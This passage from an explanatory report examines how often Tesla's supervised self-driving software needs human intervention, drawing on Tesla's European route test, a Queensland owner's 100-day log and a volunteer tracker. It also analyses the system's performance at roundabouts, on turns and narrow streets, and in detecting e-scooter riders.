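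Rain did not raise the failure rate. Tesla lists roughly 21,400 interactions under rain, of which 160 (0.7%) failed. The table does not separate light rain from heavy rain, and these interactions come from a small share of the runs.

Tesla states that the routes are a stress test and do not represent ordinary driving. A typical trip probably has fewer difficult features per kilometre, and so fewer failures. The routes are a closer match for driving in dense city centres.

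### The Queensland test

Researchers at the University of Queensland in Australia tested the system in everyday driving and got worse overall results. Zheng (2026), in *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days*, reports that he and his colleagues used a Tesla Model Y with FSD (Supervised) every day for more than 100 days. They recorded more than 500 events that they classed as safety-critical, and they intervened on every trip.

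Zheng's definition covers both cases where the driver had to step in and cases that "revealed an important limitation" in how the system read the road, so not all of the 500 events were interventions. This definition is much broader than Tesla's use of "safety-critical", under which the European test had no such events.

The total is about five events a day, but the article gives neither the distance nor the number of trips. Five events a day would mean one every 4 km if the car drove 20 km a day, or one every 12 km if it drove 60 km. The latter is close to Tesla's own rate of failed items. Without the distance, readers can't tell whether the car did worse in Queensland than in Europe.

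The absence of any clean trip is more informative. At the fixed-route rate of 3.7 failures in 72 minutes, the simple probability model predicts that about 36% of 20-minute trips would have no failures. It would then be extremely unlikely for none of a few dozen trips of that length to be clean. The system may have needed more help on Queensland roads, or the researchers may have intervened more readily than Tesla's drivers.

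Another possible explanation is that faults cluster at particular places. Zheng writes that his car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a small bridge in his neighbourhood. A fault that close to home can spoil nearly every trip, even if the rest of the drive goes well. He also writes that most of the incidents happened in everyday situations rather than rare ones, which is consistent with the car repeating the same mistakes at the same places.

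The test had no published protocol for when the driver should take over, so another team could not repeat it and expect a comparable count. It also had no comparison driver. An experienced person driving the same streets for 100 days would occasionally brake late or misjudge a merge, and the 500 events cannot be compared with human driving without a count of those mistakes.

Zheng also found the technology "far more capable than many people realise", and often smoother and more precise than a human driver. His public archive, White Box Autonomy, sets out to record good performance as well as problems, but its main aim is to document safety-critical events, especially rare ones. Anyone can contribute. The archive is useful for learning what can go wrong, but not how often, because nobody logs every uneventful kilometre.

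### What owners and independent testers report

Tesla is in the best position to count disengagements, because its cars send back data from billions of kilometres. Tesla says on the dashboard that disengagement rates fell between 2024 and 2025 while mileage grew, but the evidence it cites, Study 4, deals with driver fatigue on highways and contains no disengagement rates. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Elon Musk refuses to share the company's own figures, although he has praised a tracker that owners run.

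The FSD Community Tracker is the main public record of how the rate has changed. Volunteers log problems on the car's touchscreen as they drive and upload them later. A disengagement is critical if it involved safety, such as avoiding an accident or stopping the car from running a red light. Disengagements for wrong lanes, merging trouble or courtesy to other drivers are non-critical. The tracker's definition of a disengagement differs from the usual one, which affects the totals. Pressing the accelerator hard to avoid being hit from behind after needless braking counts as a disengagement, even though the system stays on. A light tap to nudge the car forward counts only as an intervention.

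The main measure is the average distance between critical disengagements. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that this distance had risen on highways from 85 miles with version 12.5 to 724 miles (1,165 km) with version 13.2. Musk called this evidence of exponential improvement. After the sample had almost doubled, Electrek found that the highway average had fallen to 624 miles. Across all roads, the average was 489 miles, compared with 183 for version 12.5. This was a 2.7-fold improvement, whereas Tesla had promised a five- to sixfold one.

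Later in 2025, version 13.2.9 averaged 342 miles (550 km) between critical disengagements over 40,000 miles of driving, according to Electrek. The other 13.2 releases together averaged more than 500 miles. That works out to roughly 117 critical disengagements for 13.2.9 and 100 for the rest, enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The newer release may have been worse, but its volunteers may also have driven on harder roads.

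Version 14 did much better. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog post by Roth, uses the records of 387 volunteers and puts the version 14 average at about 1,950 miles (3,100 km) per critical disengagement in June 2026. Roth estimates that about 62% of the distance in the tracker was driven on city streets. Even allowing for the volunteers' enthusiasm and differences in the roads they drove, a fivefold gain over version 13 is hard to explain by reporting habits alone.

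Roth also points out that 76% of the volunteers' version 14 records contain no critical disengagement, and argues that the software has become so reliable that the measure is hard to compute. The percentage is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because at one critical event every 1,950 miles, a volunteer who logged only 500 miles would have a 77% chance of seeing none. Roth also had to assume that drivers with a missing value in the tracker's data had no critical events.

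The improved figure is still far below the target that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of self-driving software, set for removing the supervisor. Electrek reports that he wants the cars to go as far between critical interventions as human drivers go between collisions, which Electrek puts at 700,000 miles. The version 14 average would have to increase about 360-fold to meet this target. The target is strict, since many critical interventions happen where there would have been no collision anyway.

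Professional testers have published less quantitative data. AMCI Testing, an American firm that evaluates cars, drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD (Supervised) in fair weather. Cannon (2026) reports in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* that the evaluators praised the car's control and lane position but found repeated mistakes in choosing routes and lanes, some of which forced them to take over. He does not give the number of interventions. Roth's volunteers also reported these problems, naming lane and navigation errors as the two main causes of interventions.

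There appear to be no comparable counts for Chinese city systems. The closest substitute is a comparison by one driver, Dick Helders, who had used the city system of the Chinese carmaker XPeng in China and then tried Tesla's in the Netherlands. CleanTechnica's *Netherlands FSD Drive Raises Questions* reports that the Tesla merged across several lanes at the last moment to make a turn, and that its software once stopped working altogether, after giving him adequate warning to take over. Helders judged XPeng's system more capable, but he owns an XPeng, belongs to an XPeng user group and drove the two systems in different countries, so his judgment does not establish which is better.

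His drive shows why counting disengagements would be a poor way to compare the two systems. XPeng lets the driver influence the car without switching the assistance off, while he found that Tesla's system was either on or off. The count would miss many corrections in the XPeng and make it look better than a Tesla that needed the same amount of help.

### Cautious and trusting drivers

An intervention depends on the driver's decision as well as the car's behaviour. Once the driver brakes for a cyclist, nobody can observe whether the car would have hit the cyclist or braked by itself.

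Suppose a car travels 1,000 km through a city. It makes ten errors that need correcting, and on 40 other occasions it looks uncertain but would recover without help. A cautious driver corrects all ten errors and also steps in on 20 of the uncertain occasions, making 30 interventions. A trusting driver corrects eight of the errors and steps in on two of the uncertain occasions, making ten. The car looks three times as good in the trusting driver's log, even though it is the same car and two of its errors went uncorrected.

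A drop in interventions can therefore mean better software, more patient drivers or poorer supervision. AMCI's testers warn that smoother driving lulls people into watching less closely, which would reduce interventions while making each remaining error more dangerous.

Instructions and incentives also affect the number of interventions. Tesla says it trains its engineering drivers in Europe to use the system with as little human input as possible. If its fixed-route drivers worked the same way, they probably let the car resolve doubtful situations in which an ordinary owner would have braked. They are also professionals who know the system well, and may be better at recognising when a hesitation is harmless.

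Version 14.3.3 of Tesla's FSD added an on-screen count of miles driven since the last human intervention (Tesla Oracle, *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*). This gives owners a reason not to intervene, and a driver close to a personal record may wait a moment longer before braking. Weekly recognition for top contributors on the volunteer tracker rewards people for logging more, which should make the data more complete but may also attract enthusiasts.

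Long streaks without disengaging are also poor evidence, because the ones that make the news are not typical. With more than a million people using the system, a few will have very long streaks even if the average is short. The Next Web could not verify one owner's claim to have driven 52,000 miles on version 14 without disengaging, and gives a coast-to-coast trip of 2,833 miles as the longest confirmed run. A coast-to-coast trip is also mostly highway driving.

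Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. An owner who always switches it off before a confusing junction will never log an intervention there. Tesla's test is stronger than the volunteer tracker in this respect, because the safety driver follows fixed routes and can't choose when to use the system.

### Why software versions cannot be pooled

How often the driver has to intervene can change greatly from one major software release to the next. Suppose a car covers half its distance on an older version that needs a critical correction every 300 km and half on a newer one that needs one every 3,000 km. The pooled average is one correction every 545 km, which describes neither version and would badly mislead anyone using the newer one.

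The fixed-route results probably mix two software versions. Tesla's European engineering fleet moved from version 13 to version 14 around October 2025, during the test, and the published totals are not split by version. The totals would still include a fault that Tesla fixed in October, and they would make a fault introduced in version 14 look rarer than it is because they include four months of earlier driving.

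Splitting the data by version creates the opposite problem, because each release then has few events. The tracker's figure for version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, then fell steeply when version 14.2 came out. Roth attributes the drop mainly to the small number of early testers, though some owners took it for a collapse in quality. One critical event in 15,000 km is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 2,700 km to nearly 600,000 km between events, and a second event the next day would halve the measured average.

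The group of drivers had also changed. Only selected owners had version 14.1, while Tesla offered 14.2 as a free trial to about 1.5 million cars. To check whether newcomers had lowered the figures, Roth excluded everyone with less than 50 miles in the tracker. This changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by no more than half a percentage point. But drivers with just over 50 miles are still inexperienced, and that share barely changed across version 14, so his check does not establish whether newcomers affected the figures.

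Comparing the same drivers across versions is a better method. Roth had usable records on both versions for 17 volunteers, and 12 of them did at least as well on version 14 as on version 13. His sample excludes anyone who had no critical disengagement on one of the versions, which removes many of the drivers for whom the newer software worked best.

Progress was uneven even within version 14. Roth found that version 14.3.2 brought back needless braking and navigation failures. The share of drives without any disengagement was lower than a month earlier, but the rate of critical disengagements, the safety measure, held steady. Performance began to recover with version 14.3.3.

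## Roundabouts, junctions and narrow streets

Lane errors are among the most common reasons drivers intervene, and a large roundabout leaves little time to correct them. The car has perhaps 20 seconds to choose a lane, find a gap, give way to cyclists, follow a curve beside other traffic, signal and leave. An error at one step often makes the next step harder.

### A multi-lane roundabout, step by step

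At a two-lane roundabout with four arms in a country that drives on the right, a car going left normally needs the left-hand approach lane, and a car turning right needs the right-hand one. Signs and painted arrows can change this, so the software must match its route to markings that queuing cars may cover. If it picks the wrong lane, the car can either take the wrong exit, which adds a few minutes to the trip, or cut across the neighbouring lane, which can cause a collision.

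A car entering a roundabout must give way to traffic already in it. *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026) identifies failure to yield as a key factor in roundabout accidents. The software has to measure the distance and speed of the circulating cars and also predict which of them will leave before they reach the entry. *ROSA-RL* (2026), which proposes a speed adviser for roundabouts, treats drivers' unknown intentions as a central difficulty. If the prediction is wrong, the car either pulls out in front of one that is staying in the roundabout or misses a gap it could have used.

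Cyclists may also be riding around the outer edge. On many Dutch roundabouts they have their own track there, often with priority, so a car crosses their path both entering and leaving. A human driver who is unsure what a rider will do can look for eye contact or a turn of the head. *ROSA* (2026), an earlier version of the speed adviser, notes that automated cars lack this fallback. The right way to enter a roundabout also depends on local habits. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of regional driving knowledge for AI models, a car should give way to the right in Britain, but in China it should slow down early because scooters may cut in.

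Inside the roundabout, the car has to stay in a curved lane whose markings may be worn. It must also allow for drivers who enter without giving way. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested Autoware, a different driving system from Tesla's, in simulation. Autoware had priority in the roundabout and did not respond to an aggressive driver until the other car was already in its path, which led to multiple crashes.

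A car on a roundabout has to time its exit signal well. If it signals right too early, a driver waiting at the next entry may think the car is about to leave and pull out in front of it. A late or missing signal makes that driver wait unnecessarily.

To leave a roundabout, the car must recognise its exit and, if it is in the inner lane, cross the outer one. On a tight curve, the exit can come into view late. A cyclist on the outer track may be beside or slightly behind the car as it leaves, so the side cameras matter more than the front ones at that moment. If something blocks the exit, it is usually safest for the car to go around again.

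### When a gap is long enough

Traffic engineers call a driver's decision to enter a roundabout "gap acceptance". The gap is the time between one circulating vehicle and the next, and the critical gap is the shortest one that a driver will accept.

Suppose a car enters a roundabout from a standstill, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. After 4 seconds it has covered 16 metres and reached 29 km/h, about the speed of the traffic in the roundabout. With a one-second margin, it needs a gap of 5 seconds, so a car circulating at 29 km/h must be at least 40 metres away.

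Small measurement errors use up that margin. If the other car is travelling at 36 km/h, it arrives after 4 seconds. If it is really 30 metres away, it arrives in under 4 seconds. Half a degree of uncorrected camera tilt can cause a distance error of that size.

The software could demand longer gaps, but waiting times would rise steeply. For cars that arrive at random:

**average wait = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT) ÷ q**

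Here *q* is the number of circulating cars per second and *T* is the critical gap. With 1,200 circulating cars an hour, a car with a critical gap of 5 seconds waits 8 seconds on average, while one with a critical gap of 7 seconds waits 21. The drivers behind may lose patience during the longer wait. Real traffic often arrives in bunches, which changes the exact figures.

A car that is still moving when it reaches the entry can instead compare its arrival time with that of a circulating car. *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* calculates each arrival time by taking the vehicle's distance from the point where the two paths cross, subtracting 2 metres for the vehicle itself, and dividing by its speed. An entering car 12 metres away at 18 km/h arrives in 2 seconds. A circulating car 34 metres away at 29 km/h arrives in about 4, so the entering car would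 get there about 2 seconds earlier.

### Turbo roundabouts

A turbo roundabout has spiral lanes, often separated by low kerbs, that lead each driver outwards to particular exits. Drivers must choose their lane before they enter and normally cannot change it inside. This removes the conflict between a car leaving from the inner lane and one continuing in the outer lane. But it also means that the hardest decision, choosing a lane, comes on the approach, where the software has to read the arrows in time. If the car enters in the wrong lane, the driver should let it take the wrong exit rather than steer across a kerb.

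There is little evidence on how well Tesla's system handles turbo roundabouts. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD conquers Amsterdam streets and turbo roundabouts* (2026) reports an owner's drive with version 14.2.2.5 that needed one intervention. The owner, Steven Peeters, blamed a complex road layout rather than the traffic. Very few other people had the software. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Europe* (2026) reports two surveys of about 150 Dutch Tesla owners each, in which only about 20 people in total had received the update. Peeters's drive shows that the system can manage Amsterdam's streets, but it doesn't show how often the system fails there.

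### Tesla's results by route

In its fixed-route test in six European cities, Tesla counted 6,974 roundabout interactions, and the car passed 6,900 of them (98.9%). The daytime results differ greatly between cities. The letters below stand for the six cities in the order of Tesla's tables.

| City | Roundabouts failed, daytime | Failure rate | Junctions failed, daytime | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
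| A | 2 of 840 | 0.2% | 112 of 9,520 | 1.2% |
| B | 29 of 681 | 4.3% | 158 of 10,332 | 1.5% |
| C | 2 of 186 | 1.1% | 6 of 1,612 | 0.4% |
| D | 0 of 444 | 0% | 37 of 9,619 | 0.4% |
| E | 12 of 2,755 | 0.4% | 19 of 5,035 | 0.4% |
| F | 0 of 291 | 0% | 17 of 12,709 | 0.1% |

City B had 13% of the daytime roundabout tests but 64% of the failures. At the combined rate of the other five cities, it would have had two or three failures instead of 29. The layout of particular roundabouts is the most likely reason, although heavier traffic, more cautious safety drivers or an older software version could have contributed.

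In City B, the car also failed 26 of 113 daytime highway exits. If the route there has only one such exit, the car drove the route 113 times in daylight and met about six roundabouts on each run. In that case, if all 29 roundabout failures happened at the same roundabout, the car failed there about one time in four. The car must be in the correct lane early for both exits and roundabouts, so choosing a lane too late could explain both sets of failures, but Tesla does not give the causes.

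Failures at roundabouts were more common outside daylight. Subtracting the daytime tests from the total leaves 1,777 roundabout interactions with 29 failures, a rate of 1.6% compared with 0.9% by day. Darkness may have made roundabouts harder, but the rate would also be higher if a larger share of the evening runs took place in city B.

Tesla puts all roundabouts in one category, so a quiet single-lane roundabout counts the same as a crowded three-lane one. Because only disengagements count as failures, a roundabout where the car signals wrongly or waits far too long can count as a success.

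### Roundabout drives outside Tesla's test

*First-hand Reports* includes three roundabout drives from March 2026, all of which the owner rated impressive. In one, he chose one of the most intricate roundabouts he had encountered, and the car crossed it smoothly. In another, the car made a U-turn through a highly complex roundabout, but on the approach the screen twice briefly showed a signal for the wrong lane change.

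Zheng draws a less favourable conclusion from more than 100 days of driving, writing that the system "often struggled at complex roundabouts". The log appears on his own website, so the two accounts are not independent. Both can be true, because a car can cross one difficult roundabout well and fail at others. Neither gives the number of roundabouts driven, so they do not provide a failure rate to compare with Tesla's.

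The German motoring club ADAC tested Tesla's FSD for about two hours in and around Copenhagen. *Vertrauensfrage 🚗 Tesla FSD meistert viel* (Schock, 2026) reports that the car chose a suitable lane in a two-lane roundabout but broke traffic rules four times during the test. Xataka's *Expertos en seguridad coinciden* covers the same test, with a headline claim that the system would fail a driving exam. One roundabout is too few to judge how reliably the car handles them. The Dutch regulator, RDW, carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, but the full approval file remains confidential. There appear to be no public independent results from roundabouts in British, French or Chinese cities.

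Tesla has also published a drive around Swindon's Magic Roundabout in England, which has five mini-roundabouts around a central island. *Tesla proves Full Self Driving works by tackling Swindon Roundabout* reports that the car went through it three times. Tesla chose the drive and the footage and did not publish a count of failed attempts, so this is a demonstration. Even selected footage can contain errors. Watson's *Tesla wollte autonomen Fahrassistenten feiern* reports that the Danish newspaper *Politiken* found the car making a prohibited right turn and driving on a cycle path in Tesla's Copenhagen video.

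### Turns across oncoming traffic

An unprotected turn crosses oncoming traffic that no signal has stopped. In Australia, where traffic keeps left, this is a right turn. The car must judge a gap as it does at a roundabout, but the other traffic is often faster. If the turn takes 4 seconds and the driver wants a one-second margin, an oncoming car travelling at 60 km/h must be at least 83 metres away. If that car is actually travelling at 70 km/h, most of the margin disappears.

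On 15 March 2026, the Queensland owner's car began a right turn slightly early and briefly seemed to come close to an oncoming vehicle. In another right turn that month, it cut well into the oncoming lane. The early turn suggests that the car misjudged the gap, while cutting the corner is a fault in the car's path, which is dangerous even if the gap is long enough.

*First-hand Reports* does not give speeds or distances for the early turn, so it is hard to tell how close the cars came to colliding. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades unprotected left turns by how hard the car has to accelerate to avoid a conflict. It rates values up to 0.38 metres per second squared as trivial and values from there up to 1.96 as low-risk. With similar measurements, other researchers could check the owner's judgement that the turn was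 safe.

Tesla reports 572 failures in 73,230 interactions at junctions, or 0.8%. It lists turns among its test scenarios but does not report their results separately. Driving straight across on a green light counts the same as turning left through oncoming traffic, so the failure rate for unprotected turns could be much higher.

### Late lane changes and merging by turns

At 50 km/h, a lane change that takes 4 seconds covers about 56 metres. Moving across two lanes takes more than 110 metres, plus the distance travelled while waiting for a gap. A driver who knows the junction moves over well before the arrows come into view, but the lane may already be full by the time a system that waits for the arrows tries to move over.

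The Queensland owner says this fault recurs and calls it "lane selection procrastination". In April 2026 he switched on the indicator himself and held it, but the car still delayed the move until the last second. On another trip, it turned onto a main road and went straight to the far right-hand lane, although it had to turn left shortly afterwards. He also reports that it entered a right-turn-only lane when it was meant to turn left. This report appears twice with the same wording, so both may describe one incident.

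The roads are partly to blame for late lane changes. The owner describes one section where the car moved over too late as poorly designed. He also reports that the car once moved promptly into the correct lane ahead of a right turn, so the software can plan ahead, but not reliably. A late lane change is easier for the driver to manage than most errors because it develops slowly. The driver can take over early, or take the wrong turning and let the navigation reroute.

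In a zipper merge, two lanes become one and cars from each take turns. Drivers have no clear signal to go, so each watches whether the other slows down. Zheng reports a merge in which neither his car nor the other vehicle slowed, and he had to intervene quickly. When two cars are level and moving at the same speed, one has to yield early enough for the other to notice before the lane runs out.

The system has also merged well. *First-hand Reports* describes it waiting patiently to join busy traffic on a main road, but elsewhere changing lanes in the afternoon rush hour without indicating. In Tesla's test, the car succeeded in 827 of 829 highway entries. But a highway entry usually has a long acceleration lane and a clear rule about who gives way, so this result does not show how well the car takes turns with other drivers in slow city traffic.

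### The small bridge

The car did more than weave at the small bridge in Zheng's neighbourhood. Three log entries describe what happened there, although one may be about another bridge.

- The car turned onto a narrow bridge with a pedestrian refuge (an island where people can wait) in the middle. It began to drift towards oncoming traffic, and the owner intervened immediately.
- The car was supposed to turn left onto the bridge but got stuck at the junction. The owner took over too late to make the turn and had to drive straight on.
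- On the return trip, the car was supposed to turn right and almost drove into oncoming traffic before the owner intervened.

A refuge island splits the road for a few metres, and the car has to identify the correct side. On a turn, the island comes into view while the car is still rotating, which leaves little time to correct an error. This explanation is plausible, but the reports do not include the system's planned path or other internal data that could confirm it. The car also drifted towards oncoming traffic on a small local road with a 20 km/h limit, so the bridge cannot be the whole cause.

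In such a case, if the Tesla is doing 30 km/h and an oncoming car 40 km/h, they close a 40-metre gap in about 2 seconds. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* grades encounters with an oncoming vehicle in the car's lane by the time available. Between 1.3 and 2.3 seconds is medium-risk, between 0.5 and 1.3 is high-risk, and 0.5 or less is infeasible. A driver who needs one second to react therefore moves from medium to high risk before touching the wheel. The scale assumes that the other vehicle has strayed, but the time available is the same.

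Tesla's 99.1% pass rate on bridges is consistent with these reports, because its bridge category covers stability on elevated structures in wind or narrow lanes rather than finding the correct side of an island.

### Narrow streets with parked cars

On a street 8 metres wide with a row of parked cars on each side, about 4 metres remain. Two cars, each 2.1 metres wide including mirrors, cannot pass each other. One has to stop where there is more room, and the software must decide which one before they meet. It must also distinguish a parked car from one waiting in a queue. In March 2026, the Queensland owner's car hesitated in traffic and began to pull in behind a parked car, and another driver honked.

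Drivers have reported good results on such streets. Motor24's *Tesla testa condução autónoma supervisionada nas ruas mais estreitas da Dinamarca* describes a 21-minute drive through the old centre of Aarhus, Denmark, filmed by the channel robot*irl. The car dealt with oncoming vehicles, went around parked prams and waited for bicycles, and the driver never intervened. It hesitated slightly at times and failed to signal when it moved partly into the opposite lane to avoid an obstacle. Schock reports that in the ADAC test the car also handled a narrow country road with oncoming traffic.

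Helders had a worse experience near Arnhem in the Netherlands. Some narrow roads there have no centre line, only a dotted line along each side, which drivers are expected to cross to make room for oncoming traffic. According to CleanTechnica, the Tesla tended to stay inside the line, almost forcing oncoming cars off the road. It moved over somewhat when it met a bus that was too wide to make more room. The Tesla had enough space to pass safely, so it probably misapplied the local convention rather than mismeasured the road.

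Zheng adds that the system misread steep streets crowded with parked cars, although it did well on one steep street in the log. In Tesla's test, the car passed 2,262 of 2,282 interactions at road narrowings. 32cars.ru's *Auto Bild puts Tesla FSD Supervised through its paces in Berlin* reports that the car gave way courteously on narrow stretches, but Tesla staged that drive.

### Hesitation and unsafe commitment

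A car can hesitate when it could safely go, or it can commit unsafely, either by going when it should have waited or by continuing into someone else's path. Both errors can come from the same prediction step. Autoware crashed in the roundabout after responding too late to an entering car, but at another junction it stopped during a left turn on green. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the software had predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. Making the software more cautious would reduce unsafe commitments but cause more needless stops.

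When the car commits to an unsafe manoeuvre, the driver has to brake or steer within a second or two, often without warning. Waiting to see whether the car recovers uses up that time. A driver who knows about the fault at the small bridge can avoid it by switching the system off beforehand.

When the car hesitates, the driver usually has more time to respond, and a light press of the accelerator may be enough. In April 2026, the Queensland owner's car did not move at a green left-turn signal until a gentle press of the accelerator got it going. Hesitation can still be dangerous if the car stops in the middle of a junction or surprises a driver behind.

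A driver who presses the accelerator to move a waiting car also takes over judging whether it is safe to go, and the car may be waiting for a good reason. The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026) reports that the Belgian group Johanna.be, otherwise critical of the system, found that the system often yielded proactively to pedestrians and cyclists. In a Queensland car park, a Tesla owner was puzzled when his car would not move, until he realised that the car in front was about to reverse.

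## Scooters, bicycles and mixed traffic

A person on an electric scooter looks much like a pedestrian but can travel as fast as a cyclist. Scooter riders and cyclists can switch between the road, a cycle lane and the pavement within a second or two, and many ride between queuing cars. The system has to classify each road user, estimate their speed and predict which part of the street they will use next.

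### Why riders are hard to predict

The word "scooter" covers two kinds of vehicle. A stand-up e-scooter is a narrow board with a handlebar and two small wheels, commonly ridden at 20 to 25 km/h. A motor scooter or moped has a seat and usually travels on the road with cars. Most scooters in Chinese cities are electric models with seats, and many of them use cycle lanes. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety programme, groups powered two-wheelers with cars, and cyclists with pedestrians, in its test protocol *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026). Stand-up e-scooters don't clearly belong to either group, so results for mopeds or bicycles are a poor substitute for results on e-scooters.

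An e-scooter rider seen from the front or behind is upright and about half a metre wide, like a pedestrian, and only the thin steering column and low board distinguish them. Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, report that e-scooters can reach 45 km/h and that other vehicles and street furniture often hide part of the rider. Software may then miss the rider or label them as a pedestrian, and either mistake gives the path planner wrong information.

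Riders can also take more routes than drivers. A rider approaching a junction on the pavement may stop at the kerb, ride straight over the crossing or move into the road ahead of the car. The system has to allow for all of these routes until the rider's movement rules some out. Kegalle, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out E-scooter Coming Through*, compared riders' speed and gaze on shared paths, cycle lanes and roads, and point out that few studies have examined how riding differs between them.

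In traffic jams, many riders filter, meaning they ride between lanes of slow or stationary cars. At 20 km/h, a rider covers a car's length in less than a second. The vehicles behind a car can block its side cameras' view, so the rider may have been visible to them for only a second or two when the car starts to change lanes.

Crash data suggest that e-scooter riders get hurt in much the same circumstances as pedestrians. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) cites an analysis of US crashes by Karpinski and colleagues, which found that riders were demographically similar to motorcyclists but their collisions were more like those of pedestrians, particularly at night and at junctions without signals. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Mathew, He and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which about 40% of e-scooter injuries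 happened at night. Cameras have little light at night, and at junctions without signals nothing shows road users who goes first.

### The cost of a wrong label

Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h is 18 metres from a crossing. An e-scooter rider approaching from the side at 20 km/h is 12 metres from it, so both will arrive in about 2.2 seconds. If the software assumes the rider is walking at 1.4 metres per second, it predicts that the rider will arrive more than six seconds after the car, a gap that gives no reason to slow down.

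| Road user | Speed | Distance in 2 seconds | Time to cover 12 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 5 km/h | 2.8 m | 8.6 s |
| E-scooter rider | 20 km/h | 11 m | 2.2 s |
| E-scooter rider | 25 km/h | 14 m | 1.7 s |
| E-scooter rider at the top speed Gilroy and colleagues give | 45 km/h | 25 m | 1.0 s |

The car needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 km/h, assuming a half-second response and hard braking. The software therefore has the first 9 metres, or 1.1 seconds, to detect its error.

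This is the worst case, in which the software infers speed from the label alone. A system that tracks the rider across several pictures can also measure speed directly. If it measures 20 km/h and projects the rider's motion forward, its two-second forecast will be about right whatever the label is.

The label matters more when a rider has just appeared from behind a van, because the system has few images to compare. It might then combine a rough speed measurement with the usual speed for that type of road user. If it labelled the rider a pedestrian and averaged the measured 20 km/h with walking speed, it would expect the rider to cover 7 metres in two seconds, about 4 metres less than the true distance.

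A rider waiting at the kerb causes a different problem, because the measured speed is zero. If the rider then accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, they cover 3 metres in the first two seconds, about as far as a walker. After four seconds the rider has covered 12 metres and the walker less than 6. Mislabelling the rider as a pedestrian would therefore have little effect on a two-second forecast, but would put a four-second forecast off by more than 6 metres.

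The software can also make the opposite mistake and classify someone pushing a scooter as a rider. The car may then brake for a person who is still several seconds from its path, and surprise the driver behind.

Zheng reports that the Tesla in the Queensland test made the more dangerous of these two mistakes on public roads. It mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians, which he lists among the system's recurring problems. He does not say how many riders the car met or how many it misidentified, so the error rate is unknown. Outsiders cannot check the finding against the April 2026 copy of *First-hand Reports*, because none of its 64 events includes an e-scooter.

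Zheng also does not explain how his team recognised the mistake. If they saw a pedestrian on the car's screen where there was a rider, some part of the software had failed to tell the two apart. But the screen does not show whether the car planned for someone walking or left enough room for a fast-moving rider.

To separate these possibilities, testers could have the same person approach a crossing on a scooter and then on foot, at several speeds. They would record when the car began to slow and compare its planned path with the person's movement. If the car slowed equally early for a rider and a runner at the same speed, the wrong label would matter little in that situation.

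### Detecting e-scooter riders

The closest thing to a published rate for this mistake comes from a research system. *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (2021) used one network to find people in an image and a second to decide whether each was an e-scooter rider or another pedestrian. The system mislabelled fewer than one in ten real riders (recall above 0.9), and more than nine in ten of its "rider" labels were correct (precision above 0.9).

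The system failed more often when the rider was far away and facing away from the camera, with the scooter hidden. A rider ahead of a car can stay in that position for several seconds, so the system can make the same mistake in many consecutive pictures. The error would be negligible if each picture were an independent attempt, since the camera takes many pictures of each rider.

Gilroy and colleagues created a benchmark and a detection method for partly hidden riders. The method improved on the best earlier performance by 15.93%, but that figure does not measure the share of these riders the software still misses.

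More recent work has better training data. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) criticises existing image collections that label both pedestrians and riders as "person" or leave e-scooters out. A network trained only on such collections has no labelled examples for telling e-scooter riders from pedestrians. Rasch and Pai filmed in Gothenburg, Sweden, over a full year and labelled 34,866 objects in 8,113 pictures, including 5,091 e-scooter riders. They count a rider and scooter as one object, but a person pushing a scooter as a pedestrian and a separate vehicle.

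They trained three detection models and tested them on scenes the models had not seen. The table gives the results for RF-DETR, the best model overall. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model finds each object, labels it correctly and draws a tight box around it.

| Object | Score, all sizes | Score, small in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| E-scooter rider | 0.889 | 0.499 |
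| Cyclist | 0.813 | 0.332 |
| Pedestrian | 0.629 | 0.438 |
| Parked e-scooter | 0.702 | 0.226 |
| Parked bicycle | 0.597 | 0.233 |

The highest score was for e-scooter riders, which suggests that software can learn to recognise them when it has enough correctly labelled examples. Three annotators who independently labelled a sample of the same pictures also agreed more on e-scooter riders (0.938) than on pedestrians (0.811), on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The pictures therefore usually contained enough information to identify a rider.

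Part of the gap between 0.889 and a perfect score comes from boxes that were slightly the wrong size, so the score does not mean that the model missed 11% of riders. Errors in box size affect small objects most. Still, the drop to 0.499 matters for driving because "small" includes riders who are quite close, although Rasch and Pai argue that distant road users usually pose less immediate risk. If their camera had a 90-degree view, a rider seen from behind would count as small beyond about 10 metres, and a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop. Another of their models, YOLO11, scored higher on small e-scooter riders, at 0.574.

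These scores cannot predict how a Tesla or any other car on sale would perform. Rasch and Pai filmed while walking or riding a bicycle or e-scooter, mostly by day and in good weather. A car's cameras film the street from different positions, often in worse light. The collection also leaves out mopeds, which were rare in Gothenburg.

### From detection to a safe response

Detecting a rider helps only if the car then responds correctly, and Mathew and colleagues found that few datasets cover the car's response. They recorded about 10 hours of driving in Indianapolis with cameras, lidar and satellite positioning, and extracted encounters with e-scooters lasting 2 to 30 seconds. None involved a collision or near-collision. To study dangerous encounters, they rebuilt one in a simulator and shifted the timing so that the car and the rider would reach the same point at the same time.

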